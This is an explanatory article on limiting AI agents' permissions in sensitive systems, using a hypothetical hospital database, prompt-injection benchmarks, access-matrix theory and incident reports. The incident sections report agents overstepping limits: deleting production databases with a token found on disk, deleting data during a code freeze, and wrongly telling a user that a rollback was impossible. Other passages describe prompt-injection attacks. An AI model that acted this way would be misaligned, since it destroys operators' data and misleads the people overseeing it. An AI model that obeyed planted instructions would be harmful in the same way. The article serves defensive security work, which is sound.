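# Limits on what AI agents may read, write, execute and reconfigure in sensitive systems

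## What does it mean for an AI agent to have access to a system?

An AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, running in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. Companies let such agents work for hours or days inside databases, cloud accounts and internal networks. An agent has access to a system when it can read or change the system's data, run programs there or change how the system works. Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do each of these things. Many of its methods are based on the assumption that the user is a person or a program with fixed code.

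Those methods work poorly for agents. An analyst can read a phone app's code and work out which permissions it needs before anybody installs it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has no such code, only a task in ordinary language that the user's next message can change.

In a hypothetical hospital, an agent maintains the appointment database day and night, including after the staff who set it up go home at six. It reads logs to find faults, corrects wrong or duplicate records, runs repair scripts, and changes server settings when the database slows down.

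### The agent loop

The model in an AI agent only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out its requests and can refuse them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action outside the model, such as a database query or a shell command. The harness executes any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. Bolin notes that the model can make hundreds of tool calls before replying to a single user message.

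At the hospital, the agent's first call might search the night's error log. The output shows that an import of bookings ran twice, so the second call fetches the affected records and a third deletes the duplicates. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance, and a different line in the log would have led to different calls.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reduces the loop to two equations. At step *i* the agent *A* turns the previous observation into an action, *cᵢ = A(oᵢ₋₁)*. If the action is a tool call, the environment *E* returns a new observation, *oᵢ = E(cᵢ)*. The user's request is *o₀*, and both *A* and *E* carry memory from earlier steps. In this model, the agent affects the outside world only through the tool calls *cᵢ*, which makes them a natural place for a check. Anyone who can write part of an observation also has some influence over the next action.

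A tool call must include a credential to do anything in the hospital's database. A credential is a password, key or token that the database accepts as proof of the right to act. The model's reasons for the request don't affect whether the database accepts the credential.

Where a credential is stored also matters. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service in which code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials. To steal them, an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then moved many of the tokens into a vault. When the model calls a tool that needs one of these tokens, a separate proxy fetches the token and makes the call, so neither the model nor the harness handles it. This protects the token from theft but does not narrow what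 it permits. If the token permits deletions, the model can still have a record deleted.

### What the agent is told and what it can do

An agent's operator can limit it by giving it instructions or by restricting what it is able to do, and people often confuse the two. Codex, for example, adds a message to the prompt describing which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask the user. Bolin explains that this message describes a sandbox, an enclosure that restricts a program's use of files and the network, and that the sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instructions in a prompt likewise shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows.

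If the hospital relies on the instruction "never delete a patient's record", the records are safe only if the model follows it every time, including on nights when the logs are confusing. If the agent's credential doesn't permit deleting from the patient table, the database rejects the call even if the model doesn't follow the instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues make this point about training as well as instructions. A model trained never to do something will refrain only with some probability, which varies with the input. If a check works 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it fails.

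Instructions are still needed to set limits that credentials cannot. An agent with permission to delete appointment records can delete genuine bookings as well as duplicates, and only the model's judgement, or a more specific check in the harness, prevents it from deleting the genuine ones.

A credential can also permit more than anyone meant to allow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which settles whether that request is allowed. A valid token establishes identity, but it does not show that a person with the proper authority wanted this action performed as part of this task. The hospital agent's token may give it access to patients' phone numbers, but if its job that night is to remove duplicate bookings, nobody has asked it to read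 those numbers.

### Permissions and privilege

Four kinds of permission cover most of what an agent can do in a system:

- Read permission is the right to see data, as when the hospital agent opens the error log.
- Write permission is the right to change or delete data, as when the agent moves an appointment to the correct date.
- Execute permission is the right to run programs or commands, as when the agent starts a script that rebuilds a damaged index.
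- Reconfigure permission is the right to change how a system behaves or who may do what in it, as when the agent raises the number of connections the server accepts.

Real systems divide these four kinds of access more finely. PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, has separate privileges for each. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of a chapter from the PostgreSQL manual, lists SELECT for reading; INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE for writing; EXECUTE for running functions; and ALTER SYSTEM for changing server settings. In practice the four overlap, since a script that an agent is allowed to run can often write as well.

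A system is sensitive if its exposure, alteration or outage would do serious harm. The appointment database is sensitive because it reveals who is seeing an oncologist, a wrong date can delay treatment, and the clinics cannot run without it.

Elevated privilege means rights that ordinary users of a system lack, typically over its security and settings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a privileged user as one who is authorised, "and therefore, trusted", to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. A NIST standard, reproduced in CSF Tools' *Least Privilege — Privileged Functions*, lists creating accounts and changing configuration settings among these functions. The hospital agent's job includes tuning the server, so it needs a little elevated privilege, but an administrator's credential would give it much more. The comparison below assumes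 that the hospital uses PostgreSQL and that the administrator is a PostgreSQL superuser.

| Permission | What the agent's work requires | What the administrator's credential gives |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Server logs and appointment records | Every table, including any billing data or clinical notes on the same server |
| Write | The date, time, clinic and status of an appointment | Any record, and the power to delete whole tables |
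| Execute | A fixed set of tested repair scripts | Any function or command available in the database |
| Reconfigure | A few performance settings | All settings, new accounts, other users' passwords, new administrators |

PostgreSQL's *Role Attributes* states that a superuser bypasses every permission check except the right to log in. It calls this a dangerous privilege and advises people to do most of their work without it.

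A hospital might hand the credential over anyway, because an agent with an administrator's rights won't stall overnight for lack of permission. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which security agencies from five countries wrote together, warns that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. One of its examples is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

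This conflicts with the principle of least privilege. In a classic statement of the principle, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason it gives is to limit damage from accidents and errors, so the principle applies even where there is no attacker. The paper adds that when somebody does misuse a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

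For agents, the difficulty is defining "the job". Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The agent needs to open that page and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. The hospital agent's case is harder because nobody knows what a night's work requires until the agent has read the log. Permissions that cover everything it might need on any night would give it more access than it needs on most nights.

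### Prompt injection

Errors are one reason to keep an agent's permissions narrow. Another is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, in order to redirect it. The attack works because language models operate on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024, *AgentDojo*).

Shi and colleagues trace an example through the loop. A user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The tasks are to summarise recent messages and post the summary to Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent fetches the messages, one of which contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The agent forwards the inbox and then posts the summary. The user sees the finished task and may notice nothing wrong. An agent that ignored all instructions in emails would escape this attack,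 but it could not do the job, because Alice's list also arrived in an email.

The hospital's database has an obvious opening of this kind if patients can type a reason for their visit when they book online. An attacker could enter a paragraph there that looks like a maintenance notice and tells the agent to create a new administrator account. The agent will eventually read that record while checking for duplicates. If it holds the administrator's credential, it can create the account. If it holds only the rights in the middle column of the table, the attacker may still deceive the model, but the database will reject the call. The attacker could still get the agent to move or cancel appointments, because its ordinary work requires those rights.

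### Acting without a pause

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agentic systems as "intended to operate without continuous human intervention". Continuous action here means a long run of actions with no human decision between them. The hospital agent may make thousands of tool calls between six in the evening and eight the next morning. Each call depends on results that did not exist when the staff left, so an approval given at six covers little of what the agent does overnight.

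Shi and colleagues reject having a person approve every call because it takes too much effort and removes the benefit of having an agent. The hospital would need someone awake all night to approve database queries, and that person could repair the database instead.

Continuous constraint means that limits apply to every action the agent takes, and software usually does the checking. Teaching slides from UT Austin separate two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?", which the hospital can answer independently. It can permanently block the agent from the billing tables, a limit that holds even when no staff are present. It can also require a staff member to approve the deletion of a whole table, which would be rare enough to justify a phone call.

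### How researchers score defences

Researchers usually report two numbers for a defence against prompt injection. Attack success rate is the share of test attacks that make the agent carry out the attacker's action. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes, and researchers may measure it with or without an attack under way.

The most common source of these numbers is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking applications in which an agent performs ordinary tasks for a user. The test plants hostile instructions in some of the data that the agent's tools return. Ordinary code then inspects the applications to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed code rather than a language model to judge the results because an injection that fools the agent might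 also fool a model judging it. Their first version paired 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases; *SecOPD* (2026) uses a later version with 949. A single run can count as a success for both the user and the attacker, as the case of Alice's email would.

Attack success rate and task completion rate need to be read together, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a less extreme case, using a recent model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, and PIGuard, a filter that screens for injected instructions. Without the filter, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. With the filter, the attack's success rate fell to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 89.5% to 54.4%. A hospital that installed the filter might find a large part of each night's repairs left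 unfinished.

The filter kept the attack success rate at zero only when the attack was fixed. When the researchers generated new attacks against the filtered agent, 8.2% succeeded, a higher rate than the standard attack had achieved without the filter. Some developers now include adaptive attacks in their tests. For *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), another language model served as the attacker and could refine each attempt up to six times.

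A low attack success rate is also less reassuring for an agent that works around the clock, because the rate is for a single attempt. If each planted record had an independent 1% chance of redirecting the hospital agent, the chance that at least one of a hundred would succeed would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it. AgentDojo's original tasks needed at most 18 tool calls in a row, far fewer than the hospital agent would make in a night.

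## What has gone wrong when agents had too much access?

The best-known accidents with agents involved no attacker. An agent ran into an obstacle during ordinary work and had, or found, a credential that allowed far more than the work required.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account of the accident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote it about 30 hours after the accident, when nobody yet knew whether the data had survived.

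By Crane's account, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is used for testing, on 24 April 2026. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It used a Railway token it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it also permitted deletions. The agent sent one request, which deleted the volume holding the production database that customers used. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to vanish too.

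On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding later bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Monday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data; Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) includes the message. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in its incident database, still lists "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery.

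Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request, the token on the user's machine and the production volume. It also confirms that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Only Crane reports the staging task, the credential mismatch, the token's original purpose and the nine seconds.

Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts conflict on backups and tokens. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, so deleting the volume deleted them too. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on screen, and that Railway also keeps separate copies off-site. Crane also complained that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited authority. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest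 scope available, but concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

However, a narrower token might not have saved the database. If the domains belonged to the live service, even a token limited to that project would have given access to production, and Abdelwahab describes no project token that permits domain changes but not deletions. A delay would have helped more. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletions requested directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both.

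Crane also published what the post calls the agent's confession. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards, in answer to a pointed question. The reply is more useful for the rule it quotes, which forbids destructive "git commands" (Git is a program for tracking versions of code) unless the user asks for them. The agent deleted the volume with a web request to Railway, which the rule's wording did not cover and no software blocked.

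Security executive Ram Varadarajan said of the case in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, "The agent didn't go rogue; it guessed wrong with root access." Nobody had deliberately given it that access, but in practice an agent's access includes every credential it can find and use. The hospital from the previous section could give its agent a limited account and still lose the appointment database if an old script on the same server contained the administrator's password.

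### Replit and Amazon

Nine months earlier, an agent made by Replit, which hosts the apps its customers build, had also deleted a production database, this one with records on more than 1,200 executives. The customer, Jason Lemkin, runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. He reported on X in July 2025 that the agent deleted the database during a code freeze, after being told to change nothing. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and the agent could still write to the live database. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

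The *Financial Times*, as summarised by GeekWire, reported a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that it happened after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon disputes how far the agent was to blame. A senior AWS employee also told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

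Amazon publicly blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said a role, or named set of permissions, had been misconfigured, and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. The outage affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second outage had hit AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that this other event took place elsewhere in the company.

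The two versions of the December outage are compatible. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a digest of press coverage, Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people before it can push changes. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected because of a human error. On that account, the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon's reply addresses the permissions but not the agent's choice. An engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated before deleting a live environment, though engineers make such mistakes too. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, whether a person or an agent proposed the change.

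### Cases since July 2026

These accidents have continued despite newer models and the publicity around PocketOS. In July a developer's agent, running Claude Opus 5, mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that the developer had given the agent unrestricted rights and that backups saved only part of the data. In September a developer alleged that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

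In October, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. The newspaper's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had let the agent into a server, according to *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026). The channel, TV4, postponed the premiere. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that an "AI agent that acted independently" was responsible and blamed human error and a backup that did not work. Landymore notes that this does not rule out AI involvement. The raw footage survived, so the company could edit the season again. Nobody has reported what the agent's task was (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*), so outsiders cannot tell how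 much of its access the work required.

| Case | Access the task needed | Access the agent held | Missing check | Could people undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The staging environment | Everything in the Railway account, through a token it found | A limit on what the token permitted; a delay before deletion | Yes, after about three days |
| Replit, July 2025 | None during the freeze | Write access to the live database | A barrier between development and production | Yes, by rollback |
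| Kiro, December 2025 | Changes to one AWS system; details not public | Its operator's permissions, wider than expected | A second person's approval | Yes; the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the *Financial Times* |
| Developer's database, July 2026 | A test database | Unrestricted rights, including production | A barrier between test and production | In part |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 (disputed) | Not public | A production server, according to *Aftonbladet*'s sources | A working backup; other checks unknown | No, but the raw footage survived |

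In the first four cases the agent had valid permission for the call that did the damage, so the system that received the call had no reason to refuse it.

### How much access do deployed agents hold?

Surveys suggest that broad access is common, though security companies that sell remedies for the problem paid for most of them. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said that AI in their organisation now decides and acts alone in cases that needed a person's approval a year earlier. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Illumio, which sells software for restricting connections between systems, published the survey, and the respondents came from ten markets, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is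 outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026).

The 70% figure is easy to overinterpret because it counts a company that started letting an agent sort support tickets unsupervised in the past year as well as one that lets an agent alter a live database. A narrower result from the same survey is more relevant to sensitive systems. Roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production environment without anyone checking its work.

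Other surveys suggest that these companies, or similar ones, are more cautious. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 77% hesitate to let AI act without human approval. This need not contradict Illumio's result, since a manager can hesitate over some actions and have stopped reviewing others. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate survey of 3,600 decision-makers, in which over half said that their AI can act on its own and 87% saw a gap in how their organisation approves and controls it.

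Enterprise Management Associates, an analyst firm working with the security vendor Cequence, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Although 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% said they gave agents least-privilege access. The rest relied on broad standing permissions that they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. Only 34% checked an agent's authorisation when it attempted a specific action. Almost a third of agent pilots had stalled or ended, and many of these left working credentials behind.

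Agents also use accounts that are not their own, as Kiro did. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 43% of organisations let agents use shared service accounts and 31% let them operate under a human user's identity. An agent that works this way gets all of the account's permissions. Sharing an account also makes it harder to tell afterwards who or what took an action.

Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at Illumio, told Zorz that companies rarely narrow the access they first grant because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has proved useful. Companies plan to tighten the limits once they understand the agent better, he said, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio asked respondents for their two main controls on AI, and about a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the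 least common answer.

The share of organisations reporting trouble depends heavily on the question:

- 47% had a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and 53% had agents exceed their intended permissions, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). It had 445 responses.
- 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, according to an EMA survey that Mascellino (2026) covers in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.
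- 76% had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, according to Illumio.
- 95% had encountered insider risk from AI agents, according to a survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix, another security vendor, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*.

A "warning sign" may have harmed nobody, and "insider risk" is an even looser term. Sponsors can exaggerate the results further. Zenity, which sells agent security, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of scope violations and helped write the questions. Zenity's chief executive then called such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". This was apparently because only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their permissions, but the survey's headline figure was 53%.

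Trellix also found that detection and response took 15 hours on average. This matters even if the 95% figure is inflated, because the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

### The missing rate of harm

None of these figures gives the probability that an agent's next action will do harm, and they constrain it very little. If every organisation in Illumio's survey ran the same number of agent actions in a year, *n*, and each action had the same independent probability *p* of causing an issue, the share of organisations with at least one issue would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This share equals 76% when *p* ≈ 1.43/*n*. The survey result would therefore fit a rate of about one issue per 7,000 actions if *n* were 10,000, or one per 7 million if *n* were 10 million.

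Respondents may also have under-reported incidents. If only half of organisations can audit every action, the others may have had incidents they never noticed.

Collections of incidents have the same gap. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but that count can't be used to estimate risk without the number of actions that went well. Public cases are also a skewed sample, because deleted databases make the news and blocked deletions usually don't. The cases in the table can therefore show which checks were missing, but not how often those checks work when they are present.

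The number of harms caused by excessive access is open to dispute, because AI can contribute to an outage even when no agent had too much access. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) attributes some system failures in November 2026 to patches that IT teams had rushed out to fix flaws discovered by AI. Amazon rejected reports that AI-written code had caused several outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have.

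Laboratory tests have a known number of runs, but their results may not apply to ordinary work. In one evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute writes in its *Incident Report* that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

The hospital could measure its own agent's rate of harmful tool calls by logging every call and having a member of staff check a random sample. If none of 3,000 sampled calls were harmful, the hospital could be about 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, provided the agent's work stayed the same. An agent that makes thousands of calls a night could still make several harmful ones each night at a rate just below that limit.

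## What do read, write, execute and reconfigure permissions allow?

Computer scientists describe permissions with an access matrix, a table of who may do what to which part of a system. In Lampson's *Protection* (1971), each row represents a subject (a person, program or agent that acts) and each column represents an object (anything the system protects). Each cell lists that subject's rights over that object. Subjects have columns as well as rows, because one subject can have rights over another.

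Graham and Denning then developed the matrix into a full scheme, with rules for creating subjects and for passing on and removing rights. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara (2005) believe it was the first discretionary access control scheme, in which whoever controls an object decides who else may use it.

A small matrix for the hospital might include a repair account, which is the database account used to run the tested repair scripts. It can change every table because any table may need repair.

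| Subject | Error log | Appointments | Billing tables | Repair scripts | Server settings | Agent's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read | read, write | none | execute | reconfigure (a few) | none |
| Repair account | none | read, write | read, write | read | none | none |
| Administrator | read | read, write | read, write | read, write, execute | reconfigure | reconfigure |

The agent's row lists everything it may do, and the billing column lists every subject that may use the billing tables. The last column covers a subject, the agent's account. The administrator can reconfigure that account and so change the agent's row.

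Lampson writes that designers first added protection to computers to keep one user's malice or error from harming others. The harms Lampson lists are changing or destroying data, reading it without permission, and degrading other users' service. Lampson adds that the same reasons apply to programs as to users.

### Read and write permission

Read permission lets an agent disclose data, and nobody can undo a disclosure. A hospital can change a leaked password, but it can't make a leaked diagnosis private again. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, count a read right as leaked even if the system removes it immediately after granting it, since a program could copy the file in between. Data that an agent reads also enters the model's prompt, so if an outside company hosts the model, patient records leave the hospital whenever the agent reads them, even without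 an attack or a mistake.

The hospital can limit read permission to certain fields, since PostgreSQL can grant it on single columns. To find duplicate bookings, the agent needs the patient number, date and clinic, but not the phone number or the reason for the visit. Withholding the reason for the visit also blocks prompt injection through that box on the booking form, because the agent never sees what patients typed there. A cap on the number of records read per hour could stop a hijacked agent from copying the whole database overnight, although the agent could still read some records. Read permission can also cause Lampson's third harm, because a careless query over ten years of records can slow the server until the clinics cannot use it. The hospital should limit how long a query may run.

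People can often undo a bad write if they notice it and have an earlier copy. But restoring the copy also discards every correct change made since, as happened at PocketOS. A plausible error can do more harm than an obvious deletion. If an agent moves forty chemotherapy appointments by a day, the records still look normal, and patients may miss treatment before anyone compares the records with a backup.

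The hospital can also narrow write permission by column, to the few appointment details that the agent's work requires. If the agent marks a duplicate as cancelled instead of deleting it, staff can reverse the change without a backup. A limit of, say, twenty changes an hour gives them time to notice a mistake before it affects many records. The hospital can also narrow the permission by environment, letting the agent try a new repair on a test copy with a credential that does not work on the live database.

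The damage an agent can do with write permission depends on what it can write to. If the agent can write to the folder of repair scripts and also run the files in it, it can run any program. If it can write to its own policy file, it effectively has reconfigure permission, even though the operating system lists the permission as "write".

### Execute permission

What an agent can do with permission to run a program depends on the program and the account it runs under. A tested script that rebuilds an index does one job, even if its account could do much more. A hospital can therefore let an agent run a specific program instead of giving it a broader right. For example, PostgreSQL functions normally run with the caller's rights, but a function's owner can make it run with the owner's rights instead. The agent could then call a function that merges two duplicate bookings without having any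 general right to delete.

This protection disappears when the program is a general interpreter, such as Python or a command shell, which runs whatever text it receives. Suppose the hospital lets the agent run Python under the repair account. The agent's own cell for the billing tables is still "none", but the agent can open them with a short program because the repair account may read and write every table. Harrison and colleagues write *P*[*s*, *o*] for the set of rights that subject *s* has over object *o*. If an interpreter runs as *s*, permission to use it gives the agent *P*[*s*, *o*] for every object *o* that the process can reach.

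Harrison and colleagues model a similar case as an "indirect" right, which lets one subject read a file through another that is allowed to read it. An interpreter gives broader access because it also allows writing, and because the process can often reach things outside the database's matrix, such as files on the same machine, passwords in old scripts and the open internet.

A list of approved commands does not reliably limit what an agent can execute if one of the commands is an interpreter, and some users approve whole interpreters to avoid repeated questions. A repair script that accepts any statement in SQL, the database query language, is also an interpreter. Many ordinary command-line tools can start other programs, so approving them can have the same effect.

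If the agent needs an interpreter, the hospital can run it under an account with very few rights, in a sandbox with no network access and limits on time and memory. This restricts the permissions the program runs with, rather than the program itself. Whether staff can undo the result depends on what the program did. For example, they can delete a file it created but cannot recall an email it sent.

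### Reconfigure permission

Some reconfigure rights let their holder change only settings, while others let the holder change access rights, and therefore the access matrix. *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992) makes a similar distinction: a right in a cell may authorise an operation, such as reading, or a change to other cells.

A bad setting is usually easy to reset, but its effects may be permanent. If the agent turns off logging for an hour to speed up the server, nobody can recover the missing entries. A change to access permissions can also outlast the agent's work. If the agent created an administrator account and staff reverse everything except that, whoever controls the account can still use it to create more administrator accounts.

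Lampson sets out three rules for changing the matrix:

- A subject that owns an object can give any subject any right over it.
- A subject whose right carries a "copy flag" can pass that right to others, with or without the flag.
- A subject with control over another subject can remove rights from that subject's row.

The copy flag exists because, without it, nobody could prevent an untested program from "wantonly giving away access to objects". The hospital agent's right to change appointments should have no copy flag, so the agent can use the right but not pass it to a helper.

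Lampson also notes that, under these rules, a subject that controls another can take rights away from it but cannot stop an unrelated subject from adding some. At the hospital, the owner of a separate reporting system could give the agent access to that system as a favour, and the database staff might never know. To prevent this, Lampson requires anyone who adds rights to a subject's row to have a further right, "augment", over that subject.

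If owners may remove each other's access, a program under test can lock out the person debugging it. Lampson therefore describes a "protected" right that other owners cannot remove. Without this protection, an agent that owned the maintenance system could remove the account that staff use to stop it.

The hospital can limit reconfigure permission to particular settings. Recent versions of PostgreSQL let an administrator grant the right to change one named setting. The grant doesn't restrict the setting's value, so something else, such as the harness, has to block a request to raise the connection limit to 100,000. The agent doesn't need the right to create accounts or change access rules for any of its tuning work.

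### Can a right leak?

The matrix shows what the agent can do now, but the hospital also needs to know what the agent could become able to do. For example, if the agent may create helper agents and pass rights to them, and the helpers may do the same, the hospital needs to know whether any helper could ever get the right to read the billing tables.

Harrison and colleagues studied this question for access-control systems in general. In their model, a system has a finite list of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells of the access matrix and, if so, performs a fixed series of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command checks that a subject owns a file and then gives another subject the right to read it. A starting matrix is unsafe for a right *r* if some sequence of commands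 can put *r* into a cell that did not contain it.

They proved that no general procedure can decide, for every system and starting matrix, whether the matrix is safe. The proof uses a Turing machine, an abstract computer that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The access matrix can imitate it as follows:

1. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, which owns the subject for the next square.
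2. A right that a subject has over itself stands for the symbol on its square. Another right marks the machine's position and current state.
3. Each command deletes and enters rights so as to copy one step of the machine. If the machine moves past the last square used so far, the command creates a new subject.
4. One chosen right appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches its final state.

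No procedure can always tell whether the chosen right leaks, because it could then also tell whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is known to be impossible. Harrison and colleagues even describe a single system for which no procedure gives the right answer for every starting matrix.

*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) corrects two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but the main result stands: no algorithm can decide for every system whether it is safe. An analyst may still be able to prove that one particular system is safe. The question is also decidable in principle for a real computer, because its memory is finite. However, Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when no subjects or objects can be created, so the worst cases probably take far too long to solve in practice.

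Designers can avoid the problem by restricting the rules. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* describes the take-grant model, in which a subject with a "take" right over another can acquire any right the other has, and a subject with a "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. Sandhu reports that analysts can check this model in time proportional to its size. In Sandhu's earlier model, every subject has a fixed type, and the rules specify which types may create which. Safety is decidable in that model if no chain of creation leads back to the type it started from.

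| Rules of the system | Can a procedure always decide whether a right can leak? | What the restriction gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Any commands, including creation | No | Nothing |
| One basic operation per command | Yes | A new subject has no link to its creator |
| No creation | Yes, but perhaps far too slowly | New accounts, files and helper agents |
| Take-grant | Yes, in linear time | All other ways of passing on rights |
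| Fixed types, no circular creation | Yes | Helpers that can create agents of their creator's type |
| Graham and Denning's scheme | Yes, in cubic time | Commands outside the scheme's fixed set |

Li and Tripunitara proved the last result to counter what they call the myth that safety is undecidable in discretionary access control as a whole. Cubic time is practical for many systems, though doubling the input size makes the calculation take up to about eight times as long.

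Li and Tripunitara also corrected how Harrison and colleagues treat trusted subjects, such as administrators. Harrison and colleagues removed trusted subjects from the matrix because an administrator can always grant a right, so a test that includes the administrator's decisions will report nearly every system as unsafe. Li and Tripunitara object that other subjects can still use a trusted subject as an intermediary. Their test keeps trusted subjects in the matrix and assumes only that they start no changes themselves. The hospital should treat its repair account the same way, because the agent can still act through the account even if staff trust it.

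For the hospital, the rule about types could mean that a maintenance agent may create a log-reading helper, but the helper may not create anything. A platform that lets every agent create any other agent and pass on any right has no such guarantee.

### Ceilings and separate administrators

A ceiling is an upper limit on an agent's permissions that nothing the agent does can raise. The agent's own permissions stay within the ceiling whatever grants follow, so staff can inspect one fixed list and avoid much of the work of predicting how permissions could change.

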